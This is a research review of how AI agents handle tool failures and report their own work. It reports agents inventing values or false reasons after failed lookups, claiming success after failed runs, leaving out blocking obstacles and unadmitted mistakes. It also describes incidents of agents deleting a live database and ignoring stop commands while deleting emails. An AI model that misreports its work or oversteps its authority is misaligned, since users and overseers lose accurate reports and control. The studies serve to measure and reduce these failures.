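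When the problem was a rate limit, agents did better with a vague error message than with one that accurately named the cause, although vague messages give people little to go on. With no cause to interpret, the agents apparently just tried again. In the experiment, the second attempt always succeeded immediately, but a real rate limit might have blocked it. Retrying was also safe because the failed call had never reached the service, which isn't true of every failed payment.

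The terminal command lowered the recovery rate most for GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models tested, from 75% to 6%. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 fell from 76% to 58%. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally, which fits what OpenAI tells developers about GPT-6 Astra.

In 48 of the 68 runs that GPT-6 Astra left unrepaired, it ended by leaving the problem for the user to fix. It asked the user to sign in or reconnect, said that the service needed authentication, or pointed to the command. In these messages, the agent admitted the failure but misrepresented what was needed to fix it, since it could have logged in itself.

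Toolmakers can fix this by writing error messages that name a tool the agent can call. Agent developers can't rewrite other companies' messages, but they can have a small model delete the advice before the agent reads it, which brought recovery from expired logins back to 82%. Deleting the advice wouldn't help with rate limits, because agents that saw only the cause hardly ever recovered.

### What does the agent say when a lookup fails?

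*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examines how honestly a model reports a failure when a tool returns nothing usable. In one example, a customer asks for an account balance, and the tool reports success but returns "#Zx!!" instead of the balance.

| Kind of reply | Example | What the customer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." | Try again later |
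| Invented value | "The current balance is $4,182.30." | Spend money that isn't there |
| Invented reason | "I am not able to access account balances." | Stop asking the agent about balances |

The last reply is false because the agent has a tool for looking up balances. This reply can also be the hardest to disprove. A customer can check an invented balance against a bank statement, but has no easy way to find out what the agent can do.

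In the main test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, received 688 questions of this kind about invented bank accounts, flights, stock levels and medical results. Its deployment prompt, a short set of instructions like those a company might use, told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Every lookup failed, including retries. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 14.1% of the replies as dishonest, meaning they gave either an unsupported value without a warning or a false reason for not giving a value. The rate varied greatly with the kind of failure.

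| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout, marked as an error | 0.0% |
| "Success", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "Success", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "Success", with an out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "Success", without the field that holds the answer | 14.0% |
| "Success", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "Success", with the data cut off before the value | 3.5% |

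The model always reported a failed lookup honestly when the tool marked it as an error. If the tool reported success instead, the model had to infer the failure, and it did worst when the tool returned something else in place of the answer.

The 45.3% probably overstates how many customers would be deceived, because Sethi and colleagues count a reply as a fabrication if it repeats the unusable content as the answer. "The current balance is #Zx!!" therefore counts the same as an invented sum. Someone who reads that their balance is "[REDACTED]" will realise something has gone wrong, even though the agent hasn't said so, but an old balance presented as current is much harder to spot.

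Invented reasons were rare, appearing in one of the 688 replies under the deployment prompt and 12 under a neutral prompt that didn't mention tool results. They looked more common at first because the benchmark also contained 336 questions that the tool really couldn't answer, and the judge labelled some truthful refusals to these questions as false. A human checked ten of these labels and rejected all of them. The main results exclude these questions. A judge that hasn't seen the tool's description can't tell a real limit from an invented one, and users usually haven't seen it either.

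The model gave a doubtful value with a warning in only one of 5,111 replies across the tests, so a user couldn't have relied on cautious wording to identify the bad answers.

The neutral prompt still led to dishonest replies 10.2% of the time. Prompts from three popular agent-building kits led to rates of 12.1% to 24.7%, though two of those rates came from a slightly different procedure. The researchers read the prompts of nine such kits and found no instructions in any of them for what to do when a tool fails.

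### The status line

The most effective remedy Sethi and colleagues found was to make the model write a status line, OK or FAILED, before each answer. The instruction listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. Dishonest replies fell from 97 of 688 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The change improved 92 replies and made one worse.

Telling the model to verify the result helped less than the status line. Dishonest replies fell to 6.5% when the researchers added this instruction, and to 4.5% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool's value. They think the status line works better because it gives the model something acceptable to write instead of a balance, while a model told to check the result is still expected to give one.

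This may also explain why asking agents to check each result had no effect in Kraishan's experiment. The instruction didn't describe what a failure looks like or give the agent a way to report one. Kraishan's agents also had to notice a fault in the middle of a long task, while Gemini had only a single lookup to handle. A status line might not catch a fare corrupted from £210 to £140, because that error doesn't match anything on the list of failures.

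Software can also read the status line, and could show the user a failure notice regardless of the rest of the reply. When the model wrote FAILED, the reply was honest more than 99% of the time. A missing status line is also a warning, because the model fabricated an answer in nearly half of those cases.

Every lookup in the test failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. The test therefore can't show how often the status line makes a model reject good results, which developers would need to know. The line also reduced dishonesty less under the agent-building kits' own prompts. With the worst of them, dishonest replies fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on the half of the subject areas that the researchers had held back for the final test.

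### Claims that the task is done

An agent can give a false report at the end of a task even if every tool has worked. It may have skipped a step, changed the wrong record or stopped too early. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents report success after a failed run. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of the refund.

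The main data are 9,876 customer-service conversations between agents and simulated customers, using models from eight families. A program identified failed runs by comparing the final state of the database with what the task required. Advani then sorted these runs by the wording of the agent's last message, treating "successfully" as a sign of a false success and "I cannot" as a sign of an honest failure. Human labels agreed with this method on 91.5% of 200 conversations.

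| Type of task | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failed runs | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

A customer who has just received a confirmation needs to know how likely it is to be false. If all the successful airline runs also ended with a confirmation, there were about 1,404 true confirmations and 177 false ones, so roughly one in nine was false.

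In these simulations, only the agent can change an airline booking or a retail order, but a telecom customer can also see and control the phone that needs fixing. If the agent announces a repair too early, the customer may immediately say that the phone still has no signal. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check reduces false success. However, the data include only one type of task with shared control, and fixing a phone differs from issuing a refund in many other ways.

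False success also varied widely by model, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The Qwen model tended to reason that the action should have worked rather than check whether it had.

The rate of false success was much higher in a second set of data, at 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. These runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are all old models. The figure leaves out runs in which the agent never said whether it had succeeded. The data confirm that false success isn't limited to customer service, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens with current agents.

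*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence in a stronger and more recent agent, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent attempted 361 desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets and images. It scored above the human reference level but failed 71 tasks. Of those 71 runs, 64 ended with a claim of success, 6 ran out of steps, and the provider's content filter stopped the other one. In 61 of the 64 false claims, the agent didn't mention any obstacle. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls.

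The agent was often franker in its working notes than in its final claims. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Remarks about being stuck or changing approach appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs, but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones, so they don't prove that a run failed. They do suggest that the agent made some of its false claims after noticing trouble and leaving it out of the report. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to deceive anyone.

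The desktop agent falsely claimed success in 90% of its failures, a much higher share than in Advani's airline and retail tasks. The difference in settings may explain some of the gap. A customer-service agent can pass a difficult case to a human colleague, which counts as an honest failure, but the desktop agent had nobody to pass its tasks to. Most of the desktop agent's runs succeeded, so 267 of its 331 claims of success (81%) were still true.

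### Can another model catch a false claim?

Developers often have a second language model read an agent's work and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several sets of instructions on the customer-service conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even when given the full task description. Confident closing language, which is common in false successes, swayed the judges.

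A much simpler program that counts words and phrases did better, scoring about 0.83. If people reviewed the tenth of conversations that this program ranked most suspicious, they would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half the conversations they reviewed would be false alarms. The program also needs training on the vocabulary of each business, and it performed much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

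Making an agent check its work before it claims success may be more effective than inspecting the claim afterwards. In *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026), four models wrote code to design mechanical parts, such as a flange with a ring of bolt holes. When the models had one attempt and no measurements, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) produced a part that looked valid but was wrong, along with a claim that it was finished. When the software measured each part and accepted a claim only after the model had seen the measurements of its final design, this happened in 5 of 156 attempts (3.2%).

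A further test gave the models the same measurements but let them declare a part finished without checking the final version's measurements. There were 14 silent failures in 156 attempts, so most of the improvement depended on the rule requiring that check. The benchmark has only 13 tasks, and one had an ambiguous specification. A bolt hole is also unusually easy to measure. An agent can run a similar check on a flight booking by reopening the ticket, but no measurement shows whether a summary of a long report has left out the most important point.

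### Does the agent admit earlier mistakes?

Agents also make mistakes that they could report before the task is over. For example, when a customer wants roaming on one phone line, the agent might turn it on for another. The system still returns a success message because the command itself worked.

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) saved 129 moments just after an agent had made such a mistake, then had 12 models carry on from them. Each model did so with four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a plan for repairing it. The researchers measured disclosure in telecom tasks with a simulated customer, using 18 mistakes that they knew an agent could fix.

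| Model | Told the customer, without a repair plan | Told the customer, with a repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 74% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 6% |

Without a plan, none of the other 11 models told the customer about the mistake in more than 6% of runs. Those runs cover the three lower levels of help, so they include some in which the model had been told that there was a mistake, and even which action had caused it. Failure to notice the mistake can't fully explain the silence, because most models said nothing to the customer even after the researchers had pointed it out.

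The repair plan included reminders about when to involve the customer, so some of the improvement in the last column may reflect models following instructions. Agents also didn't always fix the mistakes they admitted. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about its mistake in 61% of runs but corrected none of the errors.

The 74% is weak evidence about the newest models in general, because it comes from 54 runs by one model, and ten of the other 11 models are open-weight, several of them small. Another language model decided whether each agent had admitted the mistake, and nobody checked these judgements against human ones. Most runs also began with a mistake made by a different model, which the new model had to treat as its own. Models might be more or less forthcoming about errors they made themselves.

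An agent can also complete a task but leave a mistake uncorrected. In the AppWorld part of the study, 84 runs passed the benchmark's own success test, but 40 of them left the original error in place. In some of those runs, the error was a duplicate payment. An agent that then reports "done" is correct about the task, even though the user has paid twice.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

Newer models aren't always better at reporting what went wrong. In its November 2026 announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

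An agent can leave out a problem without saying anything false. Suppose a user asks for a summary of ten sales files and one is missing. The agent can accurately describe the other nine, and a reader who doesn't count them will assume the totals are complete. Tests for false claims of success could miss this omission.

OpenAI nevertheless treats the problem as a form of deception. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test named "Broken Search Tool" under deceptive interactions with users. The label describes the effect on the user, who ends up with a wrong belief whether or not the model has anything like an intention to mislead.

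OpenAI also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. This fits the status line results, where a few added sentences changed how honestly a model reported failures. It also means that an agent's openness about obstacles depends on the product as well as the model. Someone who uses GPT-6.2 through another company's software benefits only if that company has written similar instructions.

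## Do users notice when an agent has failed partway through a task?

If an agent doesn't report a failure, the user may still find it by checking the work, for example by opening a plane ticket or reading the code. But people don't always check, and checking doesn't always reveal the problem.

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without looking closely. Some had done so deliberately, because they were in a hurry or the task didn't matter much. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't looked closely. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several judged the work mainly by whether it ran, and one rarely looked at what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

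### Silent defects in working code

The researchers then had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each person received correct code twice, code with a silent defect twice and code with a visible failure twice. Participants could hand in their work only after it passed a set of automatic checks, and the instructions warned them that these covered only basic functions. Code with a silent defect passed the checks, while code with a visible failure did not and had a comment explaining the problem.

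Participants readily identified the visible failures, since they couldn't finish the task until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

| What happened with the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
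| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Found it with a relevant test and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

Most people who missed a defect had done some extra checking. In one task, the agent's code for adding up customers' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose this defect. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Nine of 12 people fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed another, in which the code merged classes that ran back to back. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

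More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Professional programmers also rely on automatic tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The researchers describe the developers' goal as "efficient, not perfect" oversight. This is reasonable for much of their work, but it means they can miss defects that the tests don't catch.

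### Do people know when their checking has lapsed?

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed something. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where a silent defect remained. In the first round of three tasks, confidence averaged 4.12 when the defect remained and 4.30 when they had fixed it.

Participants had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. So people may be able to tell that they checked less carefully than usual without realising that it mattered.

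Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for outward signs of a lapse, using smart glasses that tracked gaze, a watch that recorded heart and breathing data, and logs of typing and mouse movements. Across all the silent defects, people who fixed one rested their eyes on fewer points a minute than people who missed one (147 against 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another showed the opposite pattern, so gaze wasn't a reliable sign. The heart and breathing data didn't distinguish between correct code, silent defects and visible failures, or between fixed and missed defects. Adjusted for time, the amount of typing and mouse movement was about the same with silent defects as with correct code.

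Time was a better indicator of whether people had fixed the silent defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference is probably the time the repair took. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing when they fixed it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats a pause in typing as inattention could therefore interrupt the people who are checking most carefully.

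### Checking an agent's record

Many agents keep a record of their steps, which users can read to see what went wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

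In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, a participant believed a log entry that three items were in a shopping cart, although the browser had added only two.

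Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, and a written summary linked its statements to screenshots. The third, which the researchers call a specification, compared the result with the request. It listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met them, and what the agent had assumed.

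| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The flowchart encouraged people to check whether the steps made sense, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong. One participant accepted a wrong answer because "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". With the specification, someone who wanted a train ticket for Friday could check that the agent had searched for Friday. The list of assumptions also showed choices that a list of completed steps would not, such as leaving guests out of the price of a museum membership.

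This comparison is only suggestive. Each summary came with different tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full record more often.

The third study, a fairer test, compared the ordinary record with a version that added the specification and linked each item to the evidence, and it balanced the tasks between the two. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the specification and 73% without it, a negligible difference in such a small study. With the specification, they caught errors faster (230 seconds against 271), but they were also more confident that a wrong answer was right when they missed the error (4.8 out of 7 against 3.6).

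The ticks on the list may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the specification by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. Such a checklist can make an agent's false report of success more convincing.

Users can also focus so closely on an agent's work that they overlook other parts of the page. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who supervised a screen-operating agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page, which might have contained a better option.

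### Which failures are hardest to notice?

Agents fail in other ways besides producing wrong code and wrong answers. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to develop a list of 23 types of failure in seven groups. Using a language model, they found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 of the posts.

| Group | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
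|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | Runs without making progress, wastes resources or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an instruction or departs from the plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Misreports its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Oversteps what the user allowed, or asks permission needlessly | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Flatters, agrees too easily or sounds too certain | 6.8% |
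| Exposure of information | Reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes a test but misses its purpose | 1.9% |

The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on these reports. Each person rated five types of failure, so each type received only 14 to 17 ratings. People tended to expect the types they considered most serious to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These types included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking and reporting work the agent hadn't done. Flattery and unwarranted confidence are easier to see because they appear in the reply itself.

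These ratings show how noticeable people think a failure would be, not how often they would notice it. Participants who had experienced a type of failure rated it about half a point out of 5 easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible. But people can report only the failures they discovered. Only one of 14 people said an agent had exposed their information, and it may have happened to some of the others without their knowledge.

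People also forget failures they have noticed. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of this kind, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. After the participants saw the scenarios, at least one of them recognised each type from experience.

Mittal and colleagues also asked what people would do, or had done, about each failure. Immediate responses included stopping the agent and discarding its work. One programmer listed every change the agent had made, threw them all away and made the intended fix by hand. The most common long-term plan was to give the agent clearer instructions (36% of proposed measures). People more often planned to check the work themselves after a misreport, and to restrict the agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority. People who had experienced a failure preferred instructions and checking,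 and favoured restricting permissions less than those who had only imagined one.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Most logs didn't show whether anyone fixed the problem. In the episodes where the logs did show this, the agent had corrected itself without being asked in only 3% of cases.

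### How much time is there to step in?

A user who notices a failure may still be too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 publicly documented incidents by what went wrong between people and AI systems. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect. This happened in 22% of the incidents in which the system did most of the work alone (54 of 242), but in only 1% of those in which a person was more closely involved (6 of 453). As with other incident records, these shares don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

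In one incident, a coding agent in Cursor was doing a routine task for the company PocketOS in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system used for testing. The agent used an access token for Railway, a hosting service. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete live data. In about nine seconds, the agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored on the same service. Afterwards, it wrote, "I violated every principle I was given."

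An agent that sent a progress update every five seconds would have sent one message in that time. Even someone watching the screen would have had only a few seconds to read it, understand it and find a way to stop the agent.

Some users react in time but can't get the agent to stop. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw start to delete emails from a Gmail inbox. The director repeatedly sent stop commands from a phone, but they had no effect, and the director had to get to a computer to shut the agent down. By then, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

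Users can take much longer to notice a silent failure. An agent from Lovable, a tool for building applications, wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. More than 170 applications went live with the error before anyone caught it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

### Do silent failures leave trust intact?

Users seem likely to lose trust in an agent when they see it fail. They can't lose trust over a failure they don't know about, so a silent failure should leave their trust intact until the harm appears. An agent can therefore look more reliable by hiding its mistakes.

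Suppose two agents each fail 20 of 100 tasks. One reports every failure, so its user sees a success rate of 80%. The other reports none. If its user catches 39% of the failures, as participants did in the programming experiment, they know of about eight and see a success rate of 92%. The agent that reports its failures therefore looks less reliable, although both fail equally often.

Dissanayake's participants were highly confident after missing a defect, which fits this account, but they were rating their own solutions, not their trust in the agent. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) appears to conflict with it. In that experiment, an agent sometimes failed to warn participants about information they had marked as sensitive. Among the 150 people whose agent had access to such information, the 56 it failed to warn at least once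 trusted it 0.58 points less than the others on a 7-point scale. However, they may have noticed the failure by spotting the information in the agent's messages. The researchers also didn't assign the missed warnings at random, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

The first half of the claim, that visible failures reduce trust, doesn't always hold. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that their experiences of plausible but false answers hadn't changed their trust in language models, while 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant one. Some of those who reported a significant drop hadn't known that models produced such answers until the survey showed them an example.

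Mittal's participants were more willing to keep delegating to agents after a failure they had already experienced than after one they merely thought plausible, by nearly a point out of 5. They may have learned that such failures are manageable. But the study recruited people who used agents often, so it probably missed those who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

Lost trust can also return without an apology or explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then had them bet money on the robot or a coin toss. People thought the robot less reliable after some failures, but later successes restored their trust. This is reasonable if the successes are real, but some of an agent's apparent successes may be silent failures, which would restore trust just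 as well.

The kind of failure also affects how much users trust an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for several tasks. They trusted it much less after it sent an email without showing them a draft than after it identified a file, even though the file task had higher stakes. They could check the file before using it, but they couldn't take back the email. All 20 commented that the agent had sent the email without asking.

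### Does one visible failure lead to better checking?

A visible failure could make people better at finding later mistakes, or only more suspicious of everything the agent does. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of the tasks, which let them look for either effect. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure, and they didn't spend significantly longer on the later ones. The comparison is imperfect because everyone had seen a visible failure by the second round.

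People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when they had worked on correct code between the failure and the defect. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert for a short time, and that a single success can undo this.

But the second group had only six people. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, their success rate should have returned to about 40%, not dropped to 9%. Chance probably explains part of the fall, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The evidence for a brief benefit is therefore weak, and there is no good evidence of a lasting one.

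The improvement between rounds was clearer. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. The share who made extra checks stayed at about 91%, but more of them recognised the defect (54%, up from 31%). This looks more like better checking than general suspicion, and average confidence barely changed (4.17 to 4.09). However, every participant saw the results, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing them from the effect of practice. The researchers also don't report how often people changed code that was already correct, which would be a sign of indiscriminate distrust.

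If the results did help, it may be because they showed participants that their own checking was weak. By contrast, a visible failure shows that the agent can be wrong, which most users already know. One participant had felt sure of all three solutions, but checked more thoroughly after learning that one had failed. People who use agents at work seldom get a list of what they missed.

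## Which failures do users report, and which go unreported?

Developers rarely get such a list either, so they rely partly on users to report failures that their own tests missed. To report a failure, a user has to notice it, blame the system for it, think a report is worth the trouble, find somewhere to send it and describe what happened. In the flight example, silence, vague errors and false successes could each stop the traveller at a different step.

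| Step | After silence | After a vague error | After a false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | May still be waiting | Notices at once | Sees a normal confirmation |
| Blame the system | May suspect the wifi | May suspect the wording of the request | May think they typed the wrong date |
| Think a report worthwhile | Reloading is quicker | Trying again is quicker | Has a ticket to fix first |
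| Find a channel | Has no reply to rate | May see no button beside the error | Has to find an old conversation |
| Describe what happened | Has nothing to quote | Can quote a message that doesn't give the cause | Knows the ticket is wrong, but not which step failed |

Suppose that everyone notices a visible failure, and that half the people who reach each of the other four steps get past it. Users would then report one in 16 visible failures (0.5^4). If only a tenth of users notice a false success, and half still get past each of the other steps, they would report one in 160 false successes.

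For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people about how they respond when a chatbot goes wrong. Most repeated or reworded the request. Some started a new chat, tried a rival model or finished the job by hand, because "it's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". These choices make sense for the user, but the developer gets no report. Several of the five less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback. Even people who could see that an answer was wrong found it hard to explain why.

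Some users blame themselves for failures, and the assistant may encourage this. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit discussions, lists "implicating users for models' limitations" among the concerns people raised.

### How often do people give feedback?

There seem to be no public figures for how often people press the feedback buttons in the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The nearest measured rates come from more specialised products. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant at Google. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers thirteen weeks of a public tool that comments on research papers. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied software that writes up doctors' appointments in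 a large US hospital system. By contrast, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) asked participants for feedback after every completed analysis.

| Product | Feedback | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs up or down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Paper-review tool | Thumbs down | 1.0% of comments |
| Medical scribe | Written comment | 0.93% of appointments |
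| Genomics agent | Requested after each analysis | 96 submissions for 111 conversations (86.5%) |

Asking clearly helps, although the genomics participants also knew they were taking part in a study.

Users complain to the assistant more often than they press a feedback button. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, 3.9% of which contained feedback, often as brief as "wrong". At Google, a language model detected negative sentiment in about 7% of turns. But developers learn of these complaints only if someone analyses the logs. Nam and colleagues also warn that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

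Users give honest refusals lower satisfaction ratings, and they can also give high ratings to answers that mislead them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief because of the assistant got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that didn't reflect their own values, and these users often expressed regret. The raters chose to give feedback and a language model classified the conversations, so the results don't show how common either problem is. But they suggest that users who don't know they have been misled may appear satisfied in the ratings.

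### What do hospital staff report?

Doctors have strong professional reasons to care about mistakes in medical notes, but 415 of the 470 physicians in the scribe study left no written feedback between June 2024 and October 2025. The other 55 wrote 467 comments. Among the comments about safety, the most common problem was wrong medication names, doses or instructions (18.5%).

A few people can strongly affect such counts. One physician submitted 151 comments, about a third of the total. Problems with notes on sleep medicine made up 17% of the safety comments, but this seems to reflect one sleep specialist who wrote many comments, and it doesn't show that the scribe is especially bad at sleep medicine. Dai, Huang and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it, which protects the patient but leaves the developer unaware of the fault.

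Some reports turn out not to describe a fault, and a raw count of complaints would not distinguish them from those that do. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes another medical scribe, whose developers linked each of 107 feedback entries to a record of their investigation. The possible outcomes included a fix, a question to the clinician, and an explanation that the system was working as designed.

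### What do feedback forms ask?

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*. Eight had no way for users to give feedback on those features. The researchers compared the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Gemini, WhatsApp, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and six eBay features. They also had 24 eBay employees assess some of the feedback forms and 13 eBay users try a prototype.

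Most forms began with a thumbs up or down, often followed by a list of possible problems and a text box. The lists always covered answer quality, such as accuracy, relevance or tone. Only some included harm, bias or offensive content, and these options weren't always on the first screen.

Users found safety problems harder to report. When the researchers gave them a serious scenario, some skipped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which they took for a simple vote, and searched the menus for a way to report it. Some products had a separate process for legal problems, but it usually took longer and involved more text. The categories could also be confusing. Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and they doubted they could judge whether something broke privacy or copyright law.

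People also have trouble classifying problems outside AI products. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal social media posts under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a reasoned explanation. Some had help from an AI assistant that suggested one legal category and gave a reason, which didn't improve the quality of their own explanations and could make them worse. An assistant that gave arguments for and against several categories led to more accurate choices when the AI was wrong. Automatic help with a report can therefore introduce new mistakes, particularly if the user accepts the first suggestion.

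The forms are also poorly suited to agents. Many of the forms Frik and colleagues examined let people comment on a single text reply, but few let them comment on a whole chat. A failed rebooking may involve several steps, and the traveller may discover the failure days later from the ticket. If no reply arrives, the user has nothing to mark with a thumbs down.

Some products didn't confirm that they had received the feedback, and most gave no indication of what would happen to it. A few of the study's 13 users doubted that anyone would read their feedback. All 13 were eBay customers aged 36 to 70 who had to imagine the problems, so the study is better evidence of how forms can confuse people than of how many people give up on them.

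### What happens when a report meets silence?

Replies to feedback seem to be rare. In a May 2023 survey described in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 11.2% of the 152 ChatGPT users who had written open-text feedback said they had received a follow-up. The sample wasn't representative, and the product has changed since.

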